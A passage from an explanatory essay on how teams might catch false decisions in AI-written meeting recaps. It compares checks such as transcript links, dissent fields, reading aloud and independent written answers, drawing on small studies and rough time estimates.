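That is a large effect for a study of 20 people, but their questions led them straight to the faulty passages. A manager reading a meeting summary would have no such question to prompt a check of whether the team had really chosen vendor X. The doctors' notes were also only about 300 words long, while a meeting may discuss the same vendor in five places. Clinicians checked 159 of the links and found 129 completely correct. Verifying a summary and its links typically takes an expert 10 to 25 minutes per note. Still, readers answered questions significantly faster when they had links.

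The design by Kambhamettu and colleagues can also highlight every part of the source that the summary covers. In a meeting transcript, Serena's request for a second quote would stand out because it had no highlight. This could help people find what the summary left out, although the study did not test that use separately.

**A separate field for dissent and open questions.** If the recap had to list unresolved points, "Serena wants a second quote" would appear just below "The team chose vendor X", and the manager might ask how both could be true. MeetMap offers a little support for this idea. Seven participants said its labels helped them reflect and consider other views, and one said that seeing three pros and one con would prompt them to ask for more cons. These are opinions about a live map, not a test of whether recap readers catch more errors. The field could also backfire, because if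 the assistant wrote "None" under open questions, the manager would have even less reason to doubt the decision.

Before seeing the recap, each person could write one line about what the team decided, then compare the two. If all three wrote some version of "nothing yet", they would see immediately that the recap was wrong. The evidence for this comes from other settings. In the product-rating experiment, an AI summary did not change an impression that people had already formed from customer reviews. But the logic-puzzle teams that talked before seeing the chatbot's answer were also more likely to stick with a wrong answer, so the group should use the transcript, when it has one, to settle disagreements.

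**Acceptance by the task's owner.** Tom may notice that he offered to contact the vendor and never mentioned a contract, which is a reason to require acceptance from the task's owner and not just from any user. But he might accept the task without thinking about the word "contract", and correcting the task would still leave the false decision in the recap. The trials described here did not test owner acceptance either.

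The times below are rough guesses for this one decision, added up across everyone involved.

| Check | Evidence in these trials | Would it catch the error? | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read aloud | None direct | Probably, if Serena speaks up | 1 minute |
| Link to transcript | Borrowed from medical notes | Yes, if the manager clicks | 30 seconds |
| Dissent field | Comments about MeetMap | Perhaps, by revealing a contradiction | 30 seconds |
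| Independent answers | Borrowed from other experiments | Very likely | 4 minutes |
| Owner's acceptance | None direct | Perhaps, through the task | 30 seconds |

Whether a check is worth the time depends on how often such errors occur and how much harm they do. Suppose one meeting in 20 produces a false decision, and reading aloud catches half of them. A team that reads out three decisions per meeting would spend three minutes of combined time per meeting, which adds up to two hours for each error caught. Independent written answers would take 12 minutes per meeting. If they caught 90% of the errors, the team would spend about four and a half hours for each one caught. Both checks would be well worth the time if an error could lead to signing the wrong contract, but written answers are probably too much trouble for choosing a meeting room.

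If the recap left out vendor X, the team would have no line to read aloud or click on, and Tom would have no task to accept. Written answers could still reveal the omission, as long as the question is "What did we decide today?" rather than "Did we choose vendor X?"
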